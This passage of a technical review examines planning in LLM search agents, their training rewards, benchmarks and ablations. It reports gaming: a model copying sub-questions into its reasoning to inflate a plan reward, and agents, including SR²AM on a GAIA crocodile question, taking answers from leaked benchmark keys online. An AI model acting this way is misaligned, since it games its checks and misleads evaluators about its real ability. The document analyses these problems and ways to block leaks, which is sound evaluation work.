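| Reasoning tokens at the start | About 2,100 | About 4,100 |
| Reasoning tokens at step 400 | About 3,600 | About 5,500 |
| Context overflow at step 400 | Negligible | 22.4% of runs |

At the end of training, SR²AM used 34.1% fewer reasoning tokens than the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy peaked at step 200 and then declined as more of its runs overflowed, while SR²AM kept improving.

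Context overflow could account for the whole difference in accuracy. If every overflowed run failed, the ordinary model was right on about 61% of the runs it finished (47.6 out of 77.6), more than SR²AM's 56.2%. The unfinished runs were probably on harder questions, so 61% overstates how well the ordinary model would do if it finished every run. Still, SR²AM's advantage may come mainly from fitting within a context of 40,960 tokens, and it might shrink with a longer one.

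Deng and colleagues say that the structure's advantage grows during reinforcement learning. That fits the accuracy figures but not the token counts. SR²AM used about 2,000 fewer tokens than the ordinary model at the start and about 1,900 fewer at the end, as both models' reasoning grew by roughly the same amount. Nearly all of the saving was there before reinforcement learning began.

The saving probably came from the supervised stage. SR²AM first learned from 4,845 successful runs by a stronger teacher. Deng and colleagues mention no such stage for the ordinary model, which they describe only as the same base model, so it apparently had to learn to run a long search with these tools by trial and error. If so, the comparison measures the combined effect of the four-part structure and the teacher's examples, and the 8.6-point gap can't be credited to the configurator alone.

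The comparison would be fairer if the baseline had first been trained on ordinary trajectories, before its 400 steps of reinforcement learning. In the earlier comparison, where both kinds of model had a supervised stage, the models trained on structured examples led by at most 3.5 points. That test used different questions and no reinforcement learning, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the smaller lead is the better guide to what the structure adds.

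### One score for many decisions

GRPO also makes it hard for a configurator to learn from any single decision. *SearchEyes* (2026) notes that standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a model trained on the Ring-Road run, the useful critique on turn 1 and the unnecessary check on turn 7 would get equal credit for the correct final answer. The model can learn to tell them apart only over many attempts, if those with the useful critique succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues regard assigning credit to individual steps of a long run as a largely unsolved problem. According to *KnowGPO* (2026), most search agents still learn from a single right-or-wrong reward at the end of a run.

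Several methods try to reward individual steps. *SearchEyes* uses questions built from a known chain of people, places or things, and credits steps based on the links in that chain. This needs no separate model to judge the steps, but it needs questions whose solution path is known in advance. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) describes TriGRPO. On four sets of questions that need several facts, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 38.3% with TriGRPO and 31.8% with ordinary GRPO. A model half that size scored 26.6% with TriGRPO and 11.3% with ordinary GRPO.

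*DecomposeR*, the system in *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), trains its planner and its answer generator in separate stages with separate rewards. This can avoid penalizing a good plan for a bad answer, but it requires a definition of a good plan.

*DeepPlanner* (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single reward but changes how strongly it applies. Its 7-billion-parameter agent must write a plan on its first turn and can revise it later. During ordinary GRPO training, the agent's planning text had much higher *entropy* than the rest of its output (0.78 against 0.32). Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is near zero when the model is almost certain of the next one. Fan and colleagues take the difference as a sign that planning is under-trained. Part of it may arise because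 a plan can be worded well in many ways, while a tool call has to follow a fixed format.

They made two changes. The first adds a bonus to each token's advantage that grows with the token's entropy, capped so that a negative advantage cannot become positive. The second doubles the advantage of the correct attempt with the fewest tool calls in each group, provided it made at least two. Training then favours successful searches that use fewer tool calls, which SR²AM's reward does not do.

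An agent trained with ordinary GRPO and required to write a plan averaged 64.4% over seven question sets on the open web. Adding the entropy bonus alone raised the average to 66.5%, adding the doubling alone raised it to 64.7%, and adding both raised it to 67.1%. DeepResearcher, an earlier agent that was not required to plan, averaged 63.4%, so requiring a plan appears to have added only about one point. But DeepResearcher was trained on more than twice as many questions, with twice as many attempts at each, so the comparison may understate the benefit of planning.

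### Rewarding an agent for following its plan

*Plan Before Search* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewards the link between a plan and the reasoning that follows. Its agent, PL-Search, breaks a question into ordered sub-questions before it searches. For each sub-question, it reasons, sends a query, reads three documents and summarises them (a step called *refining*). After the last sub-question, it answers the original question.

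One example question asks which club the winner of the 2007 Ballon d'Or, a football award, played for in 2012. An agent without a plan put both parts of the question into a single query, found pages about the 2011 and 2012 awards, and answered "Lionel Messi". PL-Search first looked up the 2007 winner, Kaká, and then his club in 2012, Real Madrid.

PL-Search plans once for every question, even those that need a single fact, and its plan covers all the steps. Because it has no configurator to decide when to plan, its results show how a model can learn to write and use plans, but not when it should plan.

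Let $F$ be the overlap in words between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} F & \text{if } F > 0,\\ 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{plan}} & \text{if } F = 0.\end{cases}$$

The plan and format terms apply only when the answer is entirely wrong, so they can't distract a model that is already answering well. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a properly structured run, 0.5 if the model searches without reasoning immediately beforehand, and 0 if required parts are missing. Oddly, a wrong answer in a well-structured run can score 0.2, more than a long answer scores for sharing a single word with the correct one.

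To calculate $R_{\text{plan}}$, Qian and colleagues compare each sub-question $p_k$ with the reasoning $t_k$ that the agent writes for it. With $K$ sub-questions, the average overlap is

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{2\,|p_k \cap t_k|}{|p_k| + |t_k|},$$

where the vertical bars count words. $R_{\text{plan}}$ is 1 if $S$ is above 0.25, and otherwise equals $S$. For example, a sub-question of 8 words and a thought of 24 words that share 5 words have an overlap of $10/32$, or about 0.31. If the plan's other overlaps are similar, it earns the full plan reward.

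The threshold is meant to stop the model from raising its reward by copying its sub-questions word for word into its reasoning. When $S$ itself was the reward, the model learned to do this, training collapsed at around step 90, and the average score fell from 0.6 to 0.1. With the threshold, a model that already mentions the sub-question gains nothing from copying more of it. Stricter thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 lowered average accuracy from 43.0% to 42.0% and 41.6%, respectively.

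The plan reward still measures shared words, so an agent could mention a sub-question and then ignore it. However, removing the reward lowered accuracy on questions needing several facts by 1.7 points for one 3-billion-parameter model and by 2.5 points for another.

### When learning to plan fails

Qian and colleagues first tried to teach planning through reinforcement learning alone. The same reward worked for one model and failed in different ways for others, which led them to propose three conditions for success:

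1. **Enough initial entropy.** Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, started with an entropy of about 0.06 and stayed there. It wrote plans, but its reasoning had little to do with them. Asked who sings a particular country song, it sent the same query twice and named a singer who appeared in none of the documents. Qwen2.5-3B-Base, the version without instruction training, started at about 0.5 and learned successfully.
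2. **Stable training.** Qwen3-4B-Base trained normally for about 50 steps, and then its entropy rose above 2.5. Its output lost its structure and ended in fragments of symbols. Once no run had valid format, there was almost no reward left to learn from.
3. **The skill of refining.** Qwen2.5-3B-Base succeeded when it learned to summarise documents before it learned to plan. When it learned to plan first, its score reached 0.55 and then fell to 0.10. A plan is of little use to an agent that can't extract the answer to one sub-question before it moves to the next.

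These conditions describe the failures well but are less useful for predicting them. A developer can't check stability until training has begun. The evidence for each condition also comes mainly from one failed run. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, met the conditions according to Qian and colleagues, yet its accuracy peaked at about 40% near step 100 and then fell to 35% when it learned to refine and plan at the same time.

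The third condition has the strongest support, because only the order of training changed. It may also explain why the Crafter agents of Paglieri and colleagues did badly without a supervised stage. Planning depends on several other skills, and a model that has to discover them all at once rarely earns enough reward to learn any of them.

### Examples from a small model

Supervised fine-tuning solved all three problems, and the examples didn't have to come from a stronger teacher. Qian and colleagues used the one small model that had learned to plan through reinforcement learning as a *seed* for the others:

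1. Qwen2.5-3B-Base trained for 200 steps on refining and another 200 on planning.
2. It then answered the training questions, and the researchers kept runs with the right structure and a correct answer.
3. They scored these runs for the number of searches, the variety of the queries and the share of text spent on refining. They also balanced the selection so that half of the examples had two searches and 10% had four or more.
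4. Each new model imitated the resulting 4,500 examples and then had 200 steps of reinforcement learning with the full reward.

After the imitation stage, the models' entropy was between 0.12 and 0.28, a range in which training stayed stable. Using 1,500 examples instead of 4,500 lowered final accuracy only slightly, from 43.0% to 42.3%.

The researchers also replaced the seed's examples with runs from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model 24 times as large. Average accuracy was 1.0 to 1.6 points lower for the three models they tested, and reinforcement learning collapsed in several runs for two of them. Qian and colleagues suggest that a small model can't reliably reproduce a much larger model's style, so imitating it is a poor starting point for further training. The gain from the seed's examples was about 2.5 points on questions needing one fact, but averaged only about half a point on questions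 needing several, where planning should matter most.

Deng and colleagues found the opposite, that a stronger teacher greatly improved their 8-billion-parameter model. But they measured accuracy before any reinforcement learning, and their teacher was also writing examples for harder tasks. A good teacher has to be able to solve the questions and write in a style close enough to the student's for the student to copy.

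### Results in twelve settings

Qian and colleagues compared PL-Search with AutoRefine, a similar agent that refines its search results but writes no plan, in 12 settings covering Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In all 12, PL-Search did better on questions needing several facts, by an average of 5.3 points. The table averages their results by model size, with one exceptional model on its own row.

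| Models | Settings | AutoRefine | PL-Search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 billion parameters | 5 | 32.7% | 38.2% | 5.5 |
| 7–8 billion | 3 | 36.9% | 40.2% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 3 | 41.9% | 44.5% | 2.6 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | 1 | 15.1% | 33.7% | 18.6 |

Qian and colleagues warn against reading much into the last row, because that model couldn't follow AutoRefine's format in the first place. Without that row, the average gain is 4.1 points. Larger models gain less, perhaps because they already break questions down in their ordinary reasoning. Accuracy on single-fact questions stayed about the same in most settings. The plans made up only about 16% of the tokens the agent wrote.

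The comparison has the same weakness as the 8B test of SR²AM. PL-Search learned from 4,500 selected examples before reinforcement learning, and AutoRefine apparently did not, so the gains combine the effects of planning and imitation. Comparing PL-Search with an AutoRefine model that had first imitated examples without plans would have separated the two. At 3 billion parameters, TriGRPO scored 38.3% on the same four question sets, close to PL-Search's 37.0%, although the two studies may differ in other ways. Assigning credit to individual steps more accurately may therefore help a small search agent as much as explicit planning does.

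All of these tests used a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia and allowed at most five searches per question. Planning before the first search suits questions such as the one about Kaká, whose sub-questions are clear from the wording. It would suit the Ring-Road question less well, because the agent had to learn from poor results that it should start from a different clue.

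## How these agents are tested and what the scores show

PL-Search answered its test questions from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Developers usually test longer-running agents on the live web, with questions that have short answers but take many searches. They often use the benchmarks BrowseComp, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch. Deng and colleagues ran SR²AM on all three, and on eight tests of mathematics, science and table reading.

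### Three web benchmarks

A BrowseComp question, such as the Ring-Road question, gives several clues that together fit one person, place or thing, which the agent has to name. These questions are hard for people too. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a newer benchmark whose question writers first had to answer at least two of ten BrowseComp questions correctly using ordinary web search. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up on it.

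The GAIA benchmark, introduced in *GAIA* (2023), has 466 questions written by people and meant to be simple in concept but tedious to do by hand. In the question about crocodiles in Florida, for example, anyone can count the records, but only after finding the right page of the right database. According to *SCOPE* (2025), the easiest of GAIA's three levels takes one or two steps and the middle level three to five. The answers to 301 questions are private, so researchers usually test on the other 165, or on the 103 of those that need only text.

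xbench-DeepSearch belongs to a suite that aims to measure how useful agents are in professional work. The suite's paper, *xbench* (2025), starts with recruitment and marketing and describes a system that its makers will keep updating. Researchers therefore use different versions of the DeepSearch questions. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, used the version labelled 2510 and grouped it with tests of searching in Chinese.

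### How another model marks the answers

Deng and colleagues added a sentence to every question asking the agent to put its final answer in a marked box. For the three web benchmarks, GPT-4.1 then compared that answer with the known correct answer. For competition mathematics, a program checked the answers first, and a language model graded those the program couldn't.

A model judge can accept a slightly different spelling of a name, which a strict string comparison would reject. GAIA's own protocol requires an exact match, as *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) describes, so scores from the two methods are not strictly comparable. Model judges can also be oddly strict, as with the missing hyphens in SR²AM's answer to the Odobeccus question.

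The judge checks only whether the final answer is right, so a careful search, a lucky guess and an answer copied from the benchmark's own files all get the same score.

### Where the best scores stand

R&D World (2026) collected BrowseComp scores from developers' own documents in June. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 90.8% for the later Claude Opus 5 in "agentic search", probably also on BrowseComp. Pang and colleagues list 83.4% for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

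On GAIA's 103 text questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 93.1% in Pang and colleagues' own run. A year earlier, the highest GAIA score in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8%, by Claude Opus 4 at high effort. That run cost \$666 for all 165 questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for \$122. The 2510 version of xbench-DeepSearch leaves more room for improvement, since no system Pang and colleagues list scored above 72.0%.

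Small agents have improved quickly as well. In October 2026, Pang and colleagues reported that Glasseeker-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, scored 61.6% on BrowseComp. The agent has no configurator, and its training relies on generated questions and on summarising the record when it grows too long.

The harness affects all of these numbers. GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting got 48.7% on BrowseComp with the tools and limits that Deng and colleagues used, while the older GPT-5.2 has a published score of 65.8%. Deng and colleagues stopped each run after 100 turns or 60 minutes and never condensed the record, which probably hurt every system on the longest searches. Their scores are most useful for comparing systems under those limits.

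### Pass@K and reasoning tokens

The main measure of accuracy is Pass@$K$, the share of questions that an agent answers correctly in at least one of $K$ attempts. Deng and colleagues work out this share separately for each of their $M$ benchmarks and then take the plain average. If the agent solves $s_i$ of the $n_i$ questions in benchmark $i$ within $K$ attempts, its overall score is

$$\frac{100}{M}\left(\frac{s_1}{n_1} + \frac{s_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{s_M}{n_M}\right).$$

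Every benchmark has the same weight in the average, whatever its size. GAIA contributes 103 questions and Humanity's Last Exam contributes 500, so one GAIA question affects the average almost five times as much as one question from Humanity's Last Exam.

On a sample of 330 questions, the larger SR²AM had a Pass@1 of 72.8 and a Pass@3 of 82.4. If its attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed on every question, its Pass@3 would have been about 98. The much smaller rise means that the model tends to fail the same questions repeatedly. Pass@3 also overstates how useful an agent is, because the user has to know which of the three answers to believe.

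For small benchmarks, Deng and colleagues averaged the results of repeated runs, using 4 runs per question for GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch and 32 for the AIME mathematics tests. Averaging reduces the effect of chance variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from having few questions. A score of 76% on 103 questions has a standard error of about four percentage points if we treat those questions as a sample of all similar questions.

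The measure of effort is the average number of *reasoning tokens* per run. It covers everything the agent writes as free reasoning, configurator decisions and plans. It leaves out tool calls and everything the tools return, which has several consequences:

- **Code counts as a tool call.** An agent that works out a problem inside a Python script adds nothing to its count, although it generated every token of the script.
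- **The page summariser's work does not appear.** This second model reads up to 28,000 tokens per page. Ten long pages come to 280,000 tokens, about fifty times what SR²AM writes in an average run.
- **Searches appear to be free.** Xie and colleagues, in their study of over-searching, priced one search at 500 written tokens. At that price, twenty searches cost the equivalent of 10,000 tokens.
- **Reading the record appears to be free too.** The agent has to process its growing history on every turn, though saved computation from earlier turns can make this cheaper.

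The count is a reasonable measure of how much an agent deliberates, but it can't show which agent is cheaper to run, because an agent could lower its count by thinking less and searching more.

### SR²AM's results

The table shows the average over all 11 benchmarks and the three web scores, all as Pass@1. Every system listed had tools. Deng and colleagues trained the larger SR²AM from Qwen3-30B.

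| System | Reasoning tokens | Average of 11 | BrowseComp | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 5,410 | 53.1 | 1.7 | 36.9 | 36.0 |
| SR²AM, 30 billion parameters | 5,518 | 71.3 | 22.5 | 76.0 | 80.0 |
| MiroThinker-v1.5-30B | 11,295 | 74.2 | 38.6 | 84.5 | 76.5 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion | 7,432 | 60.6 | 36.9 | 67.7 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 685 billion | 3,012 | 73.2 | 38.1 | 81.3 | 58.5 |
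| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 4,822 | 78.3 | 48.7 | 83.5 | 80.8 |
| SR²AM, 8 billion | 3,698 | 57.0 | 8.4 | 46.1 | 50.5 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 3,617 | 54.7 | 9.4 | 43.5 | 64.5 |

Training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average score by 18 points with almost no increase in reasoning tokens. SR²AM's average was within three points of that of MiroThinker, an agent of the same size that reasons freely, and SR²AM used 51% fewer reasoning tokens. This comparison is the strongest evidence for Deng and colleagues' claim that SR²AM is efficient.

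Deng and colleagues also give a range of 25.8% to 95.3% fewer tokens than competitive agents of similar size. The top of the range comes from an outlier, ASearcher-Web-QWQ-v2, which wrote nearly 117,000 reasoning tokens per question. Its average score was 59.2, just under their threshold of 60 for inclusion. The bottom comes from the comparison with Tongyi DeepResearch.

Comparisons with larger models give less support to the idea that an agent needs a configurator to keep its reasoning short. DeepSeek-V3.2, the model whose reasoning SR²AM learned to imitate, wrote 45% fewer reasoning tokens than SR²AM in the same harness and scored 1.9 points higher on average. Each of its tokens takes more computation, since it has more than twenty times as many parameters. But it wrote fewer tokens without any separate planning parts, which suggests that a capable model needs less written reasoning.

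### What the average hides

Only three of the 11 benchmarks involve searching the web. Averages within each category, calculated from the published scores, show a different picture from the overall figure:

| Category | SR²AM, 30 billion | MiroThinker-v1.5-30B | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3 benchmarks) | 95.5 | 98.1 | 85.3 |
| Science (3) | 60.2 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Tables (2) | 69.5 | 68.8 | 41.8 |
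| Web (3) | 59.5 | 66.5 | 60.2 |

About two thirds of the gap in average score between SR²AM and MiroThinker comes from the web benchmarks, and BrowseComp alone accounts for half of it. MiroThinker solved 72% more BrowseComp questions than SR²AM, but this adds only 1.5 points to its lead in the average over 11 benchmarks. MATH-500 has the same weight as BrowseComp but barely distinguishes the two agents, because both score above 98% on it.

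Tongyi DeepResearch shows the effect even more clearly. It trails SR²AM by almost 11 points overall, mostly because it does badly on tables and science, but it is slightly ahead on web tasks and leads by 14 points on BrowseComp. The overall average would therefore mislead someone choosing an agent for web research. *WebSailor-V2* reports 35.3% on BrowseComp, in its own harness, for an agent built on the same Qwen3-30B-A3B model family as SR²AM, so model size doesn't explain SR²AM's 22.5%.

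The smaller SR²AM has the same weakness. Its average score was 2.3 points higher than WebExplorer-8B's, but WebExplorer led by about four points on the three web benchmarks, almost entirely because of xbench-DeepSearch.

SR²AM leads MiroThinker by 3.5 points on xbench-DeepSearch. That is three or four questions in a hundred, so it is weak evidence that SR²AM is better at this kind of search.

SR²AM's low BrowseComp score is likely due in part to keeping its entire history, which leaves little room for the long searches these questions need. Pang and colleagues tested the effect of condensing the history in their own 9-billion-parameter agent, which scored 55.5% on BrowseComp after imitation training. Reinforcement learning without condensing lowered the score to 47.0%. A version that condensed the history, and corrected for the way this splits a run into pieces during training, reached 61.6%.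 Deng and colleagues list better context management among the improvements they could make.

### The crocodile question

Agents tested on the live web can also score highly by finding the benchmark's answers online. On the GAIA question about crocodiles, SR²AM changed its answer from 7 to 6 after finding GAIA's answer key on the hosting site Hugging Face.

Deng and colleagues include two more runs on this question, one by the same model before reinforcement learning and one by the model trained on ordinary reasoning. Both found the same records and answered 7. The judge marked them wrong and SR²AM right, and the paper presents the difference as a benefit of planning ahead.

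The benchmark counts the answer as correct because it matches the key. But it is poor evidence of planning, because all three models had the same evidence from the database and drew the same conclusion. The plan did lead SR²AM to search once more, but that search helped only because someone had published the answer key. With the dataset page blocked, SR²AM would probably have kept its total of seven, and all three would have failed. An extra search would not help in this way on a user's question, which has no answer key to find.

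It isn't clear that 6 is the right count. GAIA's annotators may have counted only Nile crocodiles, or the database may have gained the Morelet's record after they wrote the question.

The dodecagon problem has a milder form of the same difficulty because SR²AM found a published solution online. Deng and colleagues don't estimate how many correct answers came from pages like these.

### How common leaks are, and how much they add

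Pang and colleagues looked for leaks in the BrowseComp runs of five open agents. They used text patterns to flag searches and page requests aimed at benchmark material. A language model then checked whether the returned content closely matched the original question, and they counted a leak only when both tests were positive. They then measured accuracy again with the leaks blocked.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, open | Accuracy on those runs, blocked | Fall in overall score (points) |
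|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 |

The overall score falls by the share of leaked runs times the accuracy lost on them. For Agents-A1, that is $0.112 \times 45.1 \approx 5.1$ points. Blocking did not change the agents' ranking but widened some of the gaps. Agents-A1 went from 0.8 to 5.8 points behind Apodex-mini.

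Anthropic found similar cases in its own models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, it corrected the model's BrowseComp scores after an improved detection process flagged more "unintended solutions". It marked three more single-agent answers as wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the team of agents, it flagged 11 answers, blocked the source pages and reran the questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic marked nine single-agent answers as wrong, which lowered that score from 74.72% to 74.01%. It also reran the questions for 11 flagged answers from the team version, and five were still correct.

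These reruns show that an agent that finds a leaked answer may also be able to solve the question without it. Counting all such runs as successes, or all as failures, misstates the agent's ability. Rerunning the question without the leak avoids this.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied medical questions, many of which examination sites and forums have copied for years. They distinguish three kinds of leak:

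1. *Benchmark metadata leakage*, in which the search results include addresses that point to a benchmark or a bank of exam questions.
2. *Question-context leakage*, in which the agent opens a page containing the question's wording or its source passage, but no answer.
3. *Explicit answer leakage*, in which a page contains both the question and its answer.

Researchers ran Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of questions and found explicit answers for almost a quarter of one older set, MedMCQA. The agent correctly answered 97.5% of the main group of these questions. In a further test, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another set, MedQA.

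Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks can inflate a score by up to 4%, based on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This estimate appears to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 whose search results contained no benchmark-related web addresses (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, and copying those could add at most two points. The rest of the difference may arise because the two groups of questions were not equally hard. Wang and colleagues say they assume equal difficulty, but their MedMCQA results cast doubt on this. On that benchmark, accuracy was lower when the agent found the question without its answer (61.7%) than when it found only a suspicious web address (84.4%), perhaps because the agent searches for the exact wording of questions that it can't otherwise solve.

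### Keeping answers out of reach

The simplest remedy is to block a list of sources. Pang and colleagues' filter blocks Hugging Face dataset pages, GitHub repositories known to hold benchmarks, and any web address containing a benchmark's name. It applies the same rules to search queries and results, and the harness also prevents agents from reading answer files on the computer running the test. A filter like this would have stopped the crocodile leak. It would miss a copy on an unlisted site, a serious gap for medical questions, and it can block pages an agent has good reason to read.

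Wang and colleagues recommend sealed test environments, private or newly generated questions, and publishing complete trajectories so that outsiders can inspect the queries and pages. A fixed collection of documents, like the one in BrowseComp-Plus, removes the problem but also much of what makes the live web difficult.

*LiveBrowseComp* uses newly written questions. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from sources such as earthquake records, sports results and reports of software vulnerabilities, and they exclude events that made world news. Reviewers rejected a question if any of three independent testers solved it within 30 minutes. The recent facts protect the benchmark only temporarily, because new models train on later data and the question set is available on Hugging Face. Its makers would have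 to keep replacing the questions to maintain that protection.

### Answers the model already knows

Fresh questions also address a problem that blocking can't solve, which is that large models can answer many benchmark questions from memory. When *LiveBrowseComp* removed all tools, MiniMax M2.5 got 44.5% of BrowseComp questions right in at least one of four attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 20.4% without tools and gained 49.4 points with them, while MiniMax gained 28.5. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp from memory, compared with an average of 1.5% for open agents built on the same 35-billion-parameter model.

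The scores Deng and colleagues collected show the same effect. Without tools, GPT-5.4 got 14.8% on BrowseComp and 48.2% on xbench-DeepSearch, while Qwen3-30B got 0.5% and 16.0%. A small agent's BrowseComp score therefore comes almost entirely from searching, which makes it a cleaner measure of search skill than a large agent's.

*LiveBrowseComp* also had six models search a fixed collection with every document supporting the answer removed. Their average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their guesses, and go wrong when they find no confirmation. That is one reason for the fall, but the collection still contained misleading documents, and the scoring gives no credit for declining to answer. An agent that drops a guess because it finds no support for it may be behaving sensibly.

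Without tools, no model answered more than 2% of the new questions correctly, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. People needed about the same effort for both sets, so the models' memory of older facts evidently accounts for a large part of the difference.

### Scoring the decisions themselves

None of these scores measures whether an agent planned at the right moments. Deng and colleagues left direct tests of the configurator's decisions and the planner's predictions to future work.

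Researchers could test the configurator's decisions by running the agent from the same point twice. Take a saved record at turn $t$ and continue it many times with a new plan and many times without one. Let $g_t$ be the difference in success rate minus an agreed cost for the extra tokens, which makes it an estimate of the planning advantage. If $u_t$ is 1 when the configurator planned and 0 when it didn't, its average loss over $n$ saved turns is

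$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\big[\max(g_t, 0) - u_t\, g_t\big].$$

Suppose planning is worth 0.10 on the first of four turns and −0.03 on each of the other three. A configurator that plans only on the first turn loses nothing, while one that plans on all four loses an average of 0.0225 per turn. Since the larger SR²AM plans on about 86% of its turns, the test would mainly show how many of those turns needed a plan.

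Researchers could control whether the model writes a plan by inserting either "None" or the opening words of a plan after its free reasoning, much as Chen and colleagues forced A²FM's modes. The free reasoning might already contain an unlabelled plan, so this would measure the value of the written plan, not of planning in general. Researchers would also need to block leaked answers first, or a plan that sends the agent back to search would look valuable whenever the search found the answer key.

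If the agent succeeds about half the time, researchers need roughly 400 continuations for each option to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference in success rate on a single turn. Averaging over many turns takes far fewer continuations per turn. However, using the same noisy runs to pick the better option and measure its value makes the configurator's loss look larger than it is. Researchers could avoid this by using separate runs for the two steps.

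Testing the planner's predictions requires no new runs, because existing runs already contain both the predictions and the results. A judge could compare each expected outcome with what the tool returned. Vague predictions would pass too easily. For example, SR²AM's expectation of finding "reliable USGS pages" in the crocodile run would match the results of many searches. The judge should therefore also compare each prediction with results from other turns. If 90% of predictions matched their own results and 70% matched unrelated ones, only the 20-point difference would reflect foresight.

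Some work from 2026 measures parts of this. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared, and found that more than half of all queries began with the model's own guesses rather than anything it had retrieved. When a search did return supporting evidence, four models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. These figures describe how an agent chooses its next search, but not whether another choice would have worked better. Zhou and colleagues came close to a test in hindsight by comparing Seer's choice of action with that of a model that knew the answer, but Seer has no configurator to assess.

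Paglieri and colleagues made the most direct attempt to assess planning decisions by having GPT-5 mini judge whether their Crafter agent replaced its plans for good reasons. Trying both choices, keeping the plan and replacing it, and counting successes would give stronger evidence than a judge's opinion. This is practical in a game that can restart from a saved state, or in a search over a fixed collection of documents.

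## Whether the separate parts help

Deng and colleagues retrained SR²AM with parts missing, though they did not run it from saved points with and without a plan. They altered the larger model's training examples in several ways, trained a 30-billion-parameter model on each version and compared the results. These removal tests are the most direct evidence on whether a planner and a configurator help enough to justify the tokens they use.

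### The removal tests

Every version answered 30 questions from each of the 11 benchmarks three times, which makes 990 runs per version. The table gives the results after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. The last row is a model that imitated the teacher's own reasoning and tool calls, with no plans added.

| Training examples | Reasoning tokens | Pass@1 | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
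| Full structure | 4,925 | 66.6 | 79.4 |
| Plans only, no free reasoning | 1,188 | 46.8 | 66.1 |
| Plans as unstructured text | 4,602 | 65.2 | 78.5 |
| A plan on every turn | 5,451 | 65.2 | 78.8 |
| No two-step limit on web plans | 4,829 | 65.3 | 77.3 |
| Teacher's ordinary reasoning | 3,844 | 65.3 | 78.5 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that every part contributes. Removing free reasoning lowers Pass@1 by far too much to be chance. The other four gaps are 1.3 or 1.4 points, about 13 or 14 runs out of 990, and chance could easily produce them.

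The *standard error*, the typical size of a chance error, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ for a score $p$ from $n$ independent runs. A score of 66.6% from 990 runs has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 2.1 points.

The runs are not independent, though, because each question appears three times and the model tends to fail the same questions repeatedly. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs on the same question, the standard error becomes

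$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,(1 + 2\rho)}.$$

The Pass@3 score implies a $\rho$ of roughly 0.6 under a common assumption about how difficulty varies between questions. That value raises the standard error to about 2.2 points, or slightly less because the test fixes the number of questions from each benchmark.

Reusing questions helps when comparing two versions, however. All the versions apparently faced the same 330 questions, so a hard question lowers every score and mostly cancels out in the difference. If two versions had the same chance of success on each question, only the luck of individual runs would separate them, and the standard error of the difference would be

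$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{n}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}.$$

Even under this favourable assumption, the four gaps are each only about one standard error. The later 6.2-point gain from reinforcement learning is more than four standard errors by the same measure, so it is clearly real.

All four versions scored below the full one, but they were all compared with the same full-version score, so one lucky result there would put all four behind. If the five were equally good, the full version would still come first one time in five. Deng and colleagues also seem to have trained each version only once. A second model trained on the same examples might score differently, and repeated test runs don't measure that variation.

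Reliably detecting a true gap of 1.4 points would take about 7,000 runs per version, or 21 per question. The evidence is even weaker for web search, because only 90 of the 330 questions come from web benchmarks and the removal tests have no separate scores for them.

### What the tests removed

The one clear result concerns free reasoning, which SR²AM shares with a plain loop. Without it, the model wrote about a quarter as many tokens and lost 19.8 points. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that free reasoning and structured plans complement each other. But in the larger model the configurator also deliberates in the free reasoning, so this test removed most of two "systems" together. It shows that a short plan can't replace free reasoning, which supporters of the plain loop would accept.

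The test that replaced the plan's fields with unstructured text did not remove planning either, because the model could still plan in prose.

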